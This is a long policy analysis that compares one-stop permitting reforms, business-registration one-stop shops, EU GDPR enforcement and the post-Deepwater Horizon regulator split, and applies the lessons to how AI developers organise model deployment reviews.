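Assembly Bill 205, which California passed in June 2022, lets developers of large clean-energy projects opt into a single review by the California Energy Commission instead of applying to the county. The county process, together with the other permits, could take five to seven years. The commission's certificate replaces most county permits, and the commission must decide within 270 days of receiving a complete application. The commission's *Opt-In Certification FAQs* (2026) mention exceptions to this deadline, such as when a significant new environmental effect comes to light after the draft report.

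California's "one-stop permit" is closer to a single timetable with separate vetoes, because several specialist agencies kept their power to refuse. According to Perkins Coie's *California Expands Energy Commission's Jurisdiction to Bolster Clean Energy Development*, the Energy Commission's certificate does not supersede the authority of the State Lands Commission, the Coastal Commission, the San Francisco Bay commission, the water boards, the air districts or the toxic-substances department. These agencies are supposed to decide within about 90 days of the certificate. The Energy Commission can fold an endangered-species permit into its own decision, but the wildlife department's biologists still influence the conditions because the legal standard has not changed. California mainly removed the veto of the county board, whose members are elected generalists.

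The two best-documented cases had opposite outcomes. Darden is a large solar and battery project in Fresno County. The commission accepted its application as complete on September 19, 2024, and certified the project 265 days later. Darden was a favourable case because the review found no significant unavoidable harm and the developer had already offered the area money and jobs.

Fountain Wind, a proposed wind farm on forested land in Shasta County, had a much harder time. The county refused it in 2021 after objections that included wildfire risk and harm to sites important to the Pit River Tribe, so the developer applied to the state instead. E&E News' *California's self-own on wind and solar* reported that the commission had still not ruled more than 650 days after the application was complete. The commission unanimously refused the project in December 2025, after its staff found significant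 unavoidable environmental harm and conflicts with local law.

The commission can approve a project that breaks local rules only if it finds that the project serves a public need that no more prudent and feasible alternative could meet. It has used this power cautiously, so a single approver may be reluctant to override an objection even when the law allows it, particularly if the approver would then take the blame.

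### Washington, Illinois and Ohio

Washington State has had a one-stop council since 1970. Its members include representatives of the state's environment, wildlife and natural-resources departments, so specialists are part of the body that weighs the evidence. The council makes a recommendation to the governor, who decides, and together they can override county rules. The attorney general appoints a lawyer to represent the environment as a formal party. Renewable developers could always apply to the counties instead, and usually did because they thought the council was slow. The legislature expanded the council's responsibilities in 2022. Since then, several large projects have reportedly taken two to four years, compared with a target of one year from a complete application. Moaveni describes this as slow but somewhat better than developers had expected.

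The council's review of the Carriger Solar project shows how specialist evidence can arrive late even in a merged process. The council finished its assessment before it had fully dealt with a confidential Yakama Nation study that found significant harm to places of cultural importance. The governor sent the project back in August 2025 and approved a revised version in December, under pressure from an approaching tax-credit deadline. The Yakama Nation went to court the same month. The county's representative on the council had also filed a formal dissent, which did not stop the project but left a public record that the county commissioners unanimously opposed it.

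Illinois left the decision with its counties but took away most of their discretion. Since 2023, a county must approve a wind or solar project that meets the state's standards. It must still hold a public hearing, but the county board often has no legal power to act on the concerns residents raise. Board members in Tazewell County said state law had tied their hands. Several counties refused projects anyway, then backed down when developers sued or threatened to. By early 2026, refusals in Will County alone had led to at least five lawsuits. Other local bodies gained bargaining power, and one township road official asked for about a million dollars for the use of local roads. Another law, in effect since June 2026, lets the state's utility regulator approve projects of 50 megawatts or more that a county has wrongly refused.

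A 2021 Ohio law gave local officials a vote, but no veto, on projects that were already in the pipeline. According to Inside Climate News, the state siting board then began to give their objections so much weight that a project had almost no chance if local officials unanimously opposed it. Ohio's regulators rejected seven projects and developers withdrew five, the most of any state in the Berkeley-led study. Open Road Renewables, which had lost one project and withdrawn another, said it would not attempt any more in Ohio.

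In Illinois, formal reviewers could no longer refuse a project, while in Ohio an advisory vote had become close to a veto. Written rules about who decides therefore don't always show who can stop a project, and the same may be true inside a company.

### Delay before the clock starts and after the permit

The main finding of Moaveni's comparison is that when a state sets a deadline for the decision, delay often moves to the check that an application is complete and to the conditions a developer must satisfy after approval.

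Reviewers have good reason to ask for everything before the clock starts, because a late discovery can make the agency miss its deadline or issue a decision that a court will overturn. The official outline of California's process gives the California Energy Commission 30 days to check an application, but the commission notes that it can also ask for more information at that stage. Staff have in some cases wanted engineering designs that were 60% to 90% finished. That work can be wasted if the environmental review then requires a redesign. Some wildlife surveys can only take place in one season, so a developer who misses it may lose several months.

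New York's legal time limit applies to the eight months after an application is complete, but not to the three years before, so a report of only the regulated time would leave out more than four-fifths of the applicant's wait. Yonkers Times' *DiNapoli* reports that when the audit came out, the office replied that it tracked and met all the time limits the law required. This reply did not contradict the auditors' complaint, because the law did not require the office to track how long an application took to become complete.

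After approval, Darden waited another 226 days for full permission to build, almost as long as the review had taken, though the commission allowed some early work in the meantime. New York permits can also require further plans for traffic, wetlands or invasive species, and a developer may spend a year settling one of them. By then, town governments have often spent the money for their own experts.

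Early work can be useful. A developer who learns about a protected habitat before fixing the layout can move a few turbines cheaply, and Moaveni recommends raising the hardest issues before the formal application. But when the permitting clock starts late, people can't tell useful preparation from time spent waiting in a queue. He proposes that Washington publish the full time each project takes, with agency time and applicant time listed separately.

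### Agencies that share a timetable

The main federal programme for coordinating permits is FAST-41, which Congress created in 2015. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Federal Permitting Under FAST-41* (2026) describes how it works. The programme is voluntary and generally open to projects that cost more than $200 million. A federal council has the agencies list every permit a project needs and agree on one public schedule, but each agency still applies its own law and makes its own decision. The programme also cut the time in which opponents can sue from six years to two.

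The longest common review is the environmental impact statement, which federal agencies must prepare for projects likely to do significant environmental harm. The median time was 41.2 months across all projects on the programme's public dashboard, 30.2 months for projects that FAST-41 formally covers, and 53.3 months for the Department of Transportation's projects. Covered projects took longer than transportation projects to get other approvals. A standard wetlands permit took a median of 27.7 months for covered projects and 10.4 for transportation projects, and endangered-species consultations with the Fish and Wildlife Service took 5.9 and 2.9 months. These mixed results are not strong evidence that coordination speeds up reviews, and the groups probably contain different kinds of project. The centre makes no before-and-after comparison and warns that its figures do not apply to projects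 outside the programme.

The dashboard is more useful for seeing how much agencies work in parallel. The average renewable-energy project needed 8.1 permits and had 4.5 in progress at once. Pipelines had similar overlap, while conventional power plants had less. Much of the overlap came from the environmental review, which gives agencies shared data and a shared project description. When the centre excluded those reviews from its analysis, overlap fell in 11 of 15 kinds of infrastructure.

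Some permits have to wait for others. The Army Corps of Engineers must identify the least damaging practicable alternative before it can approve certain work in wetlands, so it needs to know which alternatives are being considered. Wildlife officials need a settled project area before they can judge the effect on a species. A timetable can show these dependencies early and prevent needless waiting, but it cannot remove them. The gain will therefore be smaller than if all the reviews could start on the same day.

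Under President Trump's 2017 One Federal Decision order, agencies reviewing a major project were to share a timetable and sign a single joint record of their decisions, with a goal of finishing in about two years on average. Each agency kept its own legal authority. President Biden revoked the order in January 2021, and Congress put a version for highways into law later that year. The order had lasted 41 months, about as long as the median impact statement on the FAST-41 dashboard took, so few large projects could have started and finished under it.

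In 2023, Washington added a coordinated permitting route to the existing ones through its council and the counties. The state's ecology department lists the permits a project needs, works out their order and brings in tribes and residents early, but each agency still makes its own decision. Some of the people Moaveni interviewed doubted that a coordinator without authority could resolve the hardest disputes. As of his April 2026 report, no project on this route had reached a final decision, so there were no results yet from the most direct comparison of coordinated and merged decisions within the same state.

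A better timetable may also be the wrong way to fix the worst delays. *How Long Does It Take?* (Fraas, Joiner and colleagues, 2025) found that almost two-thirds of solar and wind projects under federal environmental review completed it within one to two years, but some took much longer. If a few stalled reviews cause much of the delay, a rule for escalating them could help more than reorganising every review.

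### Incomplete applications and too few reviewers

NY1's *Audit* (2024) reports that the New York auditors found missing or insufficient documents often delayed applications, which is direct evidence that some of the delay began with applicants. It doesn't show how much, because the office wasn't recording where the time went, and an applicant may call a request excessive when a reviewer considers it basic. Moaveni's interviews give some support to both applicants and reviewers. Some New York applications passed the check with few questions, others got long lists of missing items, and developers had no formal way to appeal.

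The evidence on staffing is more anecdotal and doesn't show how many months an extra reviewer would save. Many rural counties in Illinois have a single zoning officer or a part-time consultant, and no engineers or environmental experts. The state shortened the counties' deadlines without giving them a model ordinance, a checklist or training. New York's office had to hire its first staff and write its rules while already handling applications. Moaveni expects the next shortage to come during construction, when many projects may need supervision at once.

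Queueing theory explains why a modest shortage of capacity can cause long delays. Suppose a hypothetical office can finish 10 applications a month and receives 9, both at irregular intervals. In the standard model, an application spends an average of 1/(10 − 9) months there, or one month. If the office hires enough people to finish 12 a month, the average falls to 1/(12 − 9), or a third of a month. A 20% increase in capacity therefore cuts the average time by two-thirds without removing anyone's veto.

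In the same model, one kind of merger saves time. If two such offices share a single queue and either can take the next application, the average time in the system falls from one month to about 0.53 months, because neither office sits idle while the other has a backlog. But this works only if the staff are interchangeable, and specialists in different fields can't do each other's work. A company that wants this saving has to replace its specialists with generalists or limit the shared queue to work that anyone can do, such as checking forms.

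### Did the reforms save the time?

Most of these comparisons are unreliable because projects are not assigned to a route at random. In California, developers tend to choose the state when they expect the county to refuse. New Leaf Energy, for example, withdrew a battery project from Santa Cruz County after running into obstacles in a local ordinance and turned to the California Energy Commission (Bonner 2026, *BESS developer opts for California Energy Commission fast-track approval*). If hard projects go to the state and easy ones stay with the counties, the state can look slow even when it helps. Suppose easy projects take a year in a county, and hard ones take five years in a county or three with the state. The state's average would be three years and the counties' one year, even though each hard project finished two years sooner by going to the state.

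New York already had a single approver before its 2020 reforms and changed several other things at once, so its results can't isolate the effect of having one. The changes included standard conditions, simpler hearings and an easier test for waiving local laws. A binding climate target set the year before had also increased demand for permits. In Illinois, wind projects revived after 2023 even though the state had not merged the permitting decision. Federal incentives and state purchasing also helped, but clearer or more lenient standards may explain much of what people credit to one-stop permitting.

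Small baselines are another problem. California also took over responsibility for federal environmental reviews of its highway projects and claimed large time savings. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the claim rested on a baseline of five projects. With so few, one project that took ten years longer than the rest would raise the average by two years.

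A permit is also an incomplete measure of success because a permitted project may never operate. Fewer than one in five projects that ask to connect to the US grid ever do, and the average wait has grown to more than five years. Resources' *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy Projects* likewise argues that permitting and lawsuits are not the only obstacles.

The biggest gap is that these comparisons track approvals and how long they take, without measuring later effects on wildlife, wetlands or fires. A faster office is not obviously better if it lets more damaging projects through. Nilson and colleagues list environmental impact and public participation among the questions that still need research. Moaveni bases the view that New York sped up while protecting the environment on the state's detailed records and permit conditions, which show what the office required rather than how the projects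 affected the environment. Juniper Katz, a co-author of the Berkeley-led study, told UMass Amherst that its data could serve as a baseline for judging future reforms.

An accident can also determine whether a reform survives before anyone has measured its effects. In January 2025, a fire at Moss Landing burned more than half the batteries in a 300-megawatt installation. Within days, a California legislator introduced a bill that would have removed battery storage from the optional state route and required the commission to deny pending applications, according to National Law Review's *California Battery Energy Storage Systems Legislation Update* (2025). The commission had not yet certified any project under that route, so the fire was not evidence of how well the route worked.

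### What applies to releasing a model

An AI developer can apply the lessons about time from permitting fairly directly. It should start the review clock when the product team first submits a model, and record who is holding up the work at each stage. If the clock starts only once the file is declared complete, a ten-day deadline will encourage reviewers to call the file incomplete until they are nearly finished. A published list of the evidence each specialist needs would reduce disputes about completeness. Some evidence, such as alignment findings from internal use, will still take time to collect, as a seasonal wildlife survey does.

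Like a permit, approval to deploy a model can come with conditions to be met later. An AI developer might release a model on the condition that engineers strengthen a filter or add monitoring within a month. After launch, the specialist who asked for the change has much less leverage unless someone has the power to restrict the model when the work is late. A wind-farm developer, by contrast, cannot start building until the authorities have accepted certain plans.

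In New York, a draft permit takes effect automatically if the siting office misses its final deadline. This protects applicants from an idle office, and the draft already contains conditions written by staff. The same rule would be dangerous at a deployment gate. A biosecurity review may be late because the reviewers have found something they do not understand, and automatic approval would release the model anyway. An overdue review could instead go to a second expert or a senior manager, with the model on hold until someone decides.

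Standard permit conditions will be harder to copy for AI. Regulators have seen enough similar solar farms to write rules about noise and distance that last for years, but a new AI model may have an ability that none of its predecessors had. Developers can standardise the form of a test report or the minimum set of tests more safely than they can standardise the report's conclusion.

A wind farm also has a fixed site, and its neighbours know that it may affect them. They can attend a hearing, hire an expert and sue, as residents and tribes did in several of these cases. People whom a released model might harm could be anywhere and usually have no notice of the decision. Most of the long delays that hearings and lawsuits cause in permitting therefore don't occur inside an AI company, so merging its reviews cannot save that time. The company also lacks the protection that these outsiders provide.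 In the permitting cases, an office that gave up its veto could sometimes still object in public or go to court, whereas an employee whose advice the approver rejects may have no one else to appeal to.

Most of the vetoes that states removed belonged to counties and towns, which were often defending views, farmland or local control. Specialist agencies generally kept their staff, and in California many kept their vetoes. Moaveni reports no headcounts, but none of the four reforms appears to have dissolved its specialist agencies. The reforms therefore provide a good deal of evidence about overriding local opposition but very little about replacing biologists with generalists.

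Even a highly centralised siting office is separate from the company that wants the permit. New York's office gains nothing from a particular wind farm's sales, and an applicant cannot promote or dismiss the office's director. At an AI developer, the approver and the product team work for the same company, so a merger that removes the specialists' vetoes may also remove the only reviewers with no stake in the launch.

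## One-stop shops for business registration and data protection

In the permitting reforms, developers often chose their route, so easy and hard projects tended to end up in different offices. Business registration allows a fairer comparison. Mexico and Portugal opened one-stop offices in different places at different times, so economists could compare places that had one with places still waiting. Both countries used these offices for routine paperwork. The European Union's one-stop shop for data protection also handles disputed cases, and one national office in that system has built up a long queue.

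### Mexico's two-day licence

Mexico's federal government launched a fast-track registration scheme, SARE, in March 2002. A small firm in an eligible industry could get its municipal licence from one office in two days or less, compared with about 30 days before. COFEMER (2013), the federal regulator that ran the scheme, describes it as regulation that varies with risk. Officials limited it to 685 industries they considered low-risk, such as furniture making and video rental. They left out bars, hospitals and machinery makers because they did not want to reduce oversight of work prone to accidents or health hazards. Eligible firms still had to undergo health and social-security inspections, but could put them off for three months.

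*Entry regulation and business start-ups* (Kaplan, Piedra and Seira, 2011) studied 86 municipalities that adopted the scheme, using monthly social-security records from 1998 to early 2006. The simplest comparison, between early and late adopters, suggested the scheme had reduced the number of new firms by about 4%. But the late adopters depended more on exports to the United States, so the American recession hit them harder and they recovered faster afterwards. New firms had also become rarer in industries the scheme did not cover.

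The economists therefore compared eligible and ineligible industries within the same municipality. They checked whether the gap between the two grew when a one-stop office opened, and grew more than in municipalities without one. By this measure, the scheme raised the number of new firms by 4.7%, or about 2.5 firms per municipality per month. Estimates using other comparison groups ranged from 4% to 9%. The scheme had no detectable effect on hiring by existing firms or on the number of new firms with more than ten employees, as one would expect of a reform aimed at small start-ups.

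Most of the increase came in the first 15 months. Kaplan and colleagues suspect that many of the new firms had already been trading informally and registered once it became easy, though they could not show this directly. They estimated that only about 4,000 of the 75,168 firms that had registered through the scheme by July 2006 would otherwise have stayed unregistered, whereas the government credited the scheme with all of them.

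Miriam Bruhn's 2011 study of the same scheme, *License to Sell*, used household employment surveys from 34 municipalities. It found a similar percentage increase, but in the total number of registered businesses rather than the monthly number of new ones. That total is much larger, so the result implies about 251 extra firms per municipality per quarter, compared with 9 to 15 in the other study. Kaplan and colleagues called this implausible. If the effect had stayed constant until July 2006, it would have produced 79,818 extra firms, more than the scheme had registered in total.

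Their objection is weaker if the effect faded, as it did in their own data. Their records also omit firms with no registered employees, which a household survey can pick up. They calculate that correcting for this would raise their estimate to at most 6.8%, still far below Bruhn's. The safest conclusion is that the scheme led to a modest number of new registrations.

It was also very cheap. Four federal employees helped municipalities set up their offices, mostly with staff and premises the municipalities already had. Kaplan and colleagues put the cost at 5.9 million pesos and the value added by the new firms at 35.4 million. The estimate of value added is generous because it ignores any business the new firms took from existing ones, but a much smaller benefit would still cover the cost.

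The office could only speed up its own part of the process. The scheme's effect was about a third larger in municipalities where the remaining procedures were cheaper, although those places may also have had better local government in other ways. Not all informal business owners were waiting for simpler registration, either. Bruhn (2012) describes them in *A Tale of Two Species* as a mix of entrepreneurs held back by complex rules and people getting by while they look for a job.

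### What kind of firm entered in Portugal

Portugal's "On the Spot Firm" programme began in July 2005 with six offices in four counties and grew to 162 offices in 144 counties by the end of 2009. Before the reform, an entrepreneur had to complete 11 procedures and 20 forms, wait 54 to 78 days and pay almost €2,000 to register a company. At a one-stop shop, registration took about an hour and cost €360. Much of the saving came from standardisation, since founders could choose a company name from a list and use articles of association that the government had already approved.

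Branstetter, Lima and colleagues, in *Do Entry Regulations Deter Entrepreneurship and Job Creation*, used records covering almost all private firms with employees in Portugal's 308 counties from 2000 to 2008. They compared the months before and after a one-stop shop opened within the same county and year, so a county's good or bad year could not explain the result. The number of new firms rose by about 17%, and the number of jobs in them by about 22%. There was no unusual trend in the ten months before a shop opened.

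The increase came mainly from small firms in farming, construction and retail. The reform drew in founders who were more likely than other founders to be older, female and less educated. Most founders of new firms had been employees, so the reform did more than register existing businesses. But firms founded after an office opened were about four percentage points less likely to survive two years.

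The economists attribute the fall in average survival to people who would previously have stayed away but now apply. Their explanation does not involve approval, though someone worried about merged reviews might take the fall as a sign that faster approval lets in worse applicants. In a one-period version of their model, a person opens a firm if *θ*/(4*w*) − *F* is at least *w*, where *θ* is their ability as an entrepreneur, *w* is the wage they could earn elsewhere and *F* is the cost of registering. If the wage is 1, cutting the registration cost from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the minimum ability from 6 to 4.4. The extra entrants run smaller firms, and in the full model they are also more likely to close, which lowers average survival.

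A rough calculation suggests that these extra firms may have been much less likely to survive than the others. In the year before an office opened, about 83% of new firms survived for two years. If the reform added 17% more firms, the additions made up about 15% of the new total. If the other firms did as well as before, a four-point fall in the average survival rate would mean that only about 55% of the extra firms survived.

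Portugal's reform provides little evidence about the effects of weaker screening, because the old procedure had never tested whether a business was sound. The long wait and the €2,000 fee put off people with modest plans, but no official had judged those plans. Industries that needed special permits, mainly in finance, insurance and transport, kept the old procedure. The study also did not measure harm to customers or neighbours.

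A developer that simplified its submission form might see a similar change in who applies. Product teams would submit more of the models they had previously thought not worth the trouble, and a smaller share might pass even if reviewers were just as careful. The specialists would also have more to review.

Nationally, the benefits were small. Branstetter and colleagues estimated that two years of the programme in every county would create about 4,500 firms and 17,500 jobs, in a country with more than 400,000 unemployed people. In *Prometheus unbound*, a VoxEU column about the study, they warned fellow economists that overselling a favoured policy can backfire.

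### How European data regulators share a case

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, uses a one-stop shop for companies that operate in several countries. One national regulator leads each case, but the others can challenge its decision:

1. Under Article 56, the regulator in the country where the company has its main European establishment takes the lead. Regulators in other affected countries take part as "concerned" authorities.
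2. Under Article 60, the lead authority investigates, shares information and sends the others a draft decision. They have four weeks to make a "relevant and reasoned" objection.
3. If nobody objects, the draft becomes binding on all of them. If the lead authority accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to respond.
4. If the lead authority rejects an objection, Article 65 sends the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, which is made up of the EU's data protection regulators. The board has a month to decide by a two-thirds majority and can take a second month for complex cases. If it still cannot agree, it has two more weeks to decide by simple majority.
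5. The lead authority then has one month to issue a final decision that follows the board's ruling.

A single regulator can force a dispute by objecting, because the lead authority cannot simply override an objection as it could override advice. The objection is not a veto, though, because the board can reject it.

### The WhatsApp fine

Ireland led the case against WhatsApp because the company's European business is based in Dublin. The question was whether WhatsApp had properly told people what it did with their data, including people who did not use the service but whose phone numbers were in a user's contacts. The European Data Protection Board's *Binding decision 1/2021* (2021) and the Data Protection Commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* (2021), a summary by the Irish regulator, give the dates:

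| Stage | End date | Days taken |
|---|---|---|
| Irish investigation and draft, from 10 December 2018 | 24 December 2020 | 745 |
| Objections and attempts at compromise | 3 June 2021 | 161 |
| Dispute before the board | 28 July 2021 | 55 |
| Final Irish decision | 20 August 2021 | 23 |

Ireland proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million. Eight regulators from seven countries objected to parts of the draft, and the final fine was €225 million, 4.5 to 7.5 times the original proposal. WhatsApp had set aside €77.5 million, according to BNN Bloomberg's *WhatsApp in line for fine as data watchdogs resolve dispute*.

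Part of the dispute was about how to set a fine for several linked infringements. Ireland had identified three but decided to fine WhatsApp only for the worst. The GDPR says that the total fine for linked infringements must not exceed "the amount specified for the gravest infringement". Ireland and WhatsApp took this to mean the fine Ireland had worked out for that infringement. The board ruled that it meant the legal maximum, so the other infringements had to count towards the fine as well. Suppose three infringements would separately deserve fines of €50 million, €30 million and €20 million. Ireland's reading would allow a total of €50 million, while the board's could allow up to €100 million if that was proportionate and below the legal maximum.

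Other objections concerned whether the fine would deter anyone. Germany's federal regulator said that Facebook, which owned WhatsApp, would hardly notice it. Hungary and Italy argued that WhatsApp's conduct looked more than negligent. Ireland replied that these objections were poorly reasoned, and that the harm to non-users was limited because they had few rights to exercise until they joined the service. The board told Ireland to raise the fine but let Ireland set the new amount.

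The objections also changed Ireland's findings against WhatsApp. Ireland's draft treated non-users' phone numbers as anonymous once WhatsApp had scrambled them. Erdem & Erdem's *Newsletter-2021* (2021) explains that Poland's regulator pointed out that WhatsApp would have wider duties to those people if the scrambling did not guarantee anonymity. The board required Ireland to change its draft.

The board also reversed a decision made inside the Irish regulator, which divides each inquiry between an investigator and a separate decision-maker. The investigator had proposed a finding that WhatsApp did not properly explain the "legitimate interests" it relied on to use some data, but the decision-maker rejected it. The board's ruling forced Ireland to add that finding, according to GRC World Forums. Without the other regulators, the rejection would have stood.

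The case shows that reviewers with a right of appeal can make a large difference without much delay, though it doesn't prove that €225 million was the right fine. Ireland, as lead authority, spent 745 of the 984 days on its own investigation and draft. Objections and negotiation then took 161 days, the board took 55, and Ireland took 23 to finalise the decision, so dealing with the disagreement took less than a quarter of the total.

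### Ireland as a bottleneck

Facebook, Apple, Google and Twitter all had their European headquarters in Ireland, so one regulator became responsible for most of the biggest technology companies (Space Daily, *Ireland fines WhatsApp 225 mn euros for breaching EU privacy laws*). In July 2021, the Irish regulator had at least 28 investigations open into such companies, ten of them into Facebook. *WhatsApp privacy case must be decided in a month, EU watchdog says* (Foo, 2021) called the WhatsApp decision "long-delayed". After Ireland fined WhatsApp, a critic quoted in Reuters' *Irish data privacy watchdog fines WhatsApp 225 million euros* urged it to finally decide its many other WhatsApp cases.

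The Irish regulator described its WhatsApp investigation as "lengthy and comprehensive", and the board's chronology partly supports that description. WhatsApp responded formally to the draft inquiry report, to two preliminary decisions and to the material that Ireland sent to the board. A faster process that denied the company those chances to respond might not have survived in court. But more than eight months passed between the investigator's final report and the first preliminary decision, and the chronology does not show how much of that time the case spent waiting.

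When a backlog is stable, the average time per case equals the number of open cases divided by the number finished each year. If an office with 28 open investigations finished seven a year (an invented figure), each would take four years on average. Idle staff in Lisbon or Warsaw could do little to raise the number finished each year if only Dublin could issue the draft.

A Portuguese founder could register a business at any one-stop shop in the country, and the government could open more where demand was high. The offices were interchangeable because registration required almost no judgement. A company under investigation for a data protection breach in Europe, by contrast, has a single lead authority, and the difficult part is deciding what the law means and how serious the breach was.

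The old arrangement might still have been slower. Without a one-stop shop, WhatsApp might have faced a separate investigation in each country and received conflicting orders. The WhatsApp case doesn't show which arrangement is faster, because there is no comparable case from the same period in which every regulator acted alone.

### New deadlines that do not apply yet

The EU has adopted a regulation to speed up these cases. It came into force on January 1, 2026 (McMahon, *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*), but its main procedures cover only investigations opened or complaints lodged after April 2, 2027 (Matheson, *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*). As of December 2026, regulators therefore still use the old procedures, which will continue to apply to most of the existing backlog. The new rules on disputes before the board can apply to older cases if a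 regulator refers them after the start date.

A lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, and can extend this by up to 12 months for complex cases. Ireland took about 24 and a half months from opening the WhatsApp inquiry to circulating its draft. On that count, Ireland would have missed the normal limit but met the extended one.

The regulation, formally the European Parliament and Council's *additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025), also separates simple cases from difficult ones. A regulator can close a complaint about a person's data rights early if the company has fixed the problem and the person does not object within four weeks. If the facts and the law are clear, the lead authority can use a "simple cooperation" procedure with fewer steps and a 12-month limit for the draft decision, according to Arthur Cox's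 *Cross-border processing complaints* (2025). Any other regulator concerned can move the case to the full procedure by objecting within two weeks. Cases that raise general legal questions or affect large numbers of people in several countries should not normally use the simple procedure.

In the full procedure, the lead authority must send the other authorities a summary of the key issues within three months of confirming that it is in charge. They then have four weeks to comment. Their comments could reveal a dispute like the one over WhatsApp's scrambled phone numbers before the lead authority has spent two years preparing a decision based on its own answer.

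A decision remains valid even if the regulator misses a deadline, so a company can't escape a penalty because an office was slow. This also weakens the deadlines. The strongest pressure to meet them comes from other regulators. If another regulator has warned that people need protection and the lead authority still misses an extended deadline, the law presumes that the case is urgent, and the other regulator can take temporary measures in its own country.

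### Routine and contested files at a deployment gate

A better form may do little for a single approver at an AI lab, as some invented figures show. Suppose the approver has 20 working days a month and receives 40 submissions. A routine submission takes half an hour, and a contested one takes three days of reading reports and questioning specialists. If four are contested, they take 12 days, and the other 36 take just over two. Removing all the routine work would free only those two days. If six were contested, the approver would need slightly more than 20 days, and a backlog would grow.

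The lab could appoint several approvers, but product teams might then look for the most lenient one. It could also copy the EU's simple procedure and approve small updates on a short form unless a specialist team asks for a full review within, say, two days. This would let each specialist team send an update to full review without giving it a veto over the release. The product team should not decide alone which updates are routine, since it benefits most from the faster route.

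WhatsApp kept operating throughout the investigation, so the delay left its users and their contacts without a remedy. A developer normally holds back an unreleased model until it passes the deployment gate, so a slow decision there harms the developer and its customers. The European cases are closer to a review of a model already in use. For such a review, a lab could give its specialists a temporary power like the one in the new regulation, letting them switch off a worrying feature until the approver decides.

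## Accident and crisis inquiries into merged and divided oversight

Permitting studies can measure delay well because every project has a start and finish date. They are much worse at measuring rare disasters. Suppose one approval in 1,000 leads to a disaster. A study of 460 projects, the number in the main survey of state energy permits, would then have a 63% chance of containing no disasters. If a reform doubled the risk, that chance would still be 40%, so finding no disasters would be weak evidence that the reform was safe.

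Accident inquiries cover only decisions that ended badly, but investigators can spend months on a single decision, question the people involved and read their emails. They often find out who saw the danger and why that person didn't stop it.

### One agency for leasing, revenue and safety

Until 2010, the Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased seabed in US federal waters to oil and gas companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds and enforced safety rules for drilling. On April 20, 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped.

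MMS itself came from a merger. Before 1982, one bureau of the Interior Department sold offshore leases while another managed them and collected royalties. The public-policy scholar Christopher Carrigan recounts in *Reform in Real Time* that a congressional committee blamed that division for "neglect, duplication, and turf wars". A product team facing four separate safety reviews might make similar complaints.

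The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama appointed to investigate the blowout, reported in January 2011 that MMS's mixed duties had confused its goals and left it more open to outside pressure. The law required MMS both to speed up offshore development and to protect workers and the environment. Politicians wanted lease revenue and companies wanted quick permits, so development tended to take priority. Co-chair Bob Graham described the result as "revenue trumping safety", according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. Revenue is also far easier to count than accidents prevented, which is the kind of imbalance Holmstrom and Milgrom warn about in their model.

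The agency also lacked technical skill. It had 55 inspectors in 1985 and 58 about two decades later, while the number of producing deepwater wells grew from 65 to more than 600. Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010) reports that commission co-chair William Reilly said regulators had "failed utterly" to keep up with deepwater technology. MMS did not require a negative-pressure test, in which a crew lowers the pressure inside a well to see whether oil or gas leaks in, and the Macondo crew misread the one it ran.

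The National Commission listed nine decisions by BP, Halliburton and Transocean that had increased the risk at Macondo. All nine had a safer alternative, and seven saved time. According to the list, MMS approved only one of them, the plan to set a cement plug unusually deep in the well. Better engineers at MMS might have rejected that plan, but they would have needed different rules to catch most of the others. The commission also thought it wrong to blame MMS alone. In a passage quoted in Legal Planet's *plenty of blame to go around* (2011), it attributed the agency's weakness to industry and politicians, who had resisted stricter rules and adequate funding for years.

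### Split in 2010 and merged again in 2026

A month after the blowout, the Interior Department announced that it would divide MMS into three. The revenue office separated that October. A year later, the department split leasing from safety, creating the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement.

The commission wanted a more independent safety agency than this. The agency's director would have an engineering or technical background and serve a fixed term of five or six years, and oil industry fees would fund its work. Safety engineers would be able to deny drilling permits, which this report would class as a veto. Environmental scientists would have a strong advisory review, with their own reporting line and a chief whose judgement would carry "significant weight" in leasing decisions.

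Carrigan argues that the split changed little. The revenue staff had always worked in Colorado, far from the offshore staff on the Gulf coast, and the two groups had trouble even sharing data. This weakens the theory that collecting revenue corrupted safety inspections, although pressure for revenue could still have reached the inspectors through the agency's leaders or Congress. Leasing and safety, by contrast, had been closely connected and remained so after the split. The two new bureaus shared an office in New Orleans and a computer system, and a task force listed 49 points at which they depended on each other. One official said that staff could still "walk down the hall" to resolve problems.

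Before the spill, hardly anyone had complained that MMS combined too many jobs. Several bills in Congress would have reorganised the agency, but none proposed breaking it up, and some would have merged it further. Congress had also lost interest in offshore safety. Between 1982 and 1995, MMS staff testified at 22 hearings that dealt substantially with regulation, but they testified at only one in the next 14 years. An independent safety agency with the same budget and inattentive overseers might also have missed the dangers at Macondo.

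It is also impossible to isolate the effect of the split, because at about the same time the government tightened its drilling rules, required companies to adopt safety-management systems and sought more money for oversight. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2017) combines the MMS case with statistical analysis and concludes that keeping competing missions in one regulator can sometimes be better than separating them.

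In July 2026, the government merged leasing and safety again. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* puts both under one director and leaves revenue separate. It argues that the two bureaus duplicated managers and computer systems, and that the disaster's root causes lay mainly with the companies rather than with the organisation of MMS. The commission traced the immediate causes to the companies, but it also called for fundamental reform of the regulator's structure. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that former investigators have warned of trouble for safety and environmental oversight. Days before the order, Democratic lawmakers had asked for an inquiry into the plan (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*).

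Seven weeks after the merger, the new agency's acting director announced a move to Halliburton (Patteson, 2026, *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). The commission's staff had criticised MMS for its closeness to the industry, but a job change is not evidence about any safety decision. The order allows nine months to settle the agency's structure, so the merger has no safety record yet.

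### Engineers who could only ask

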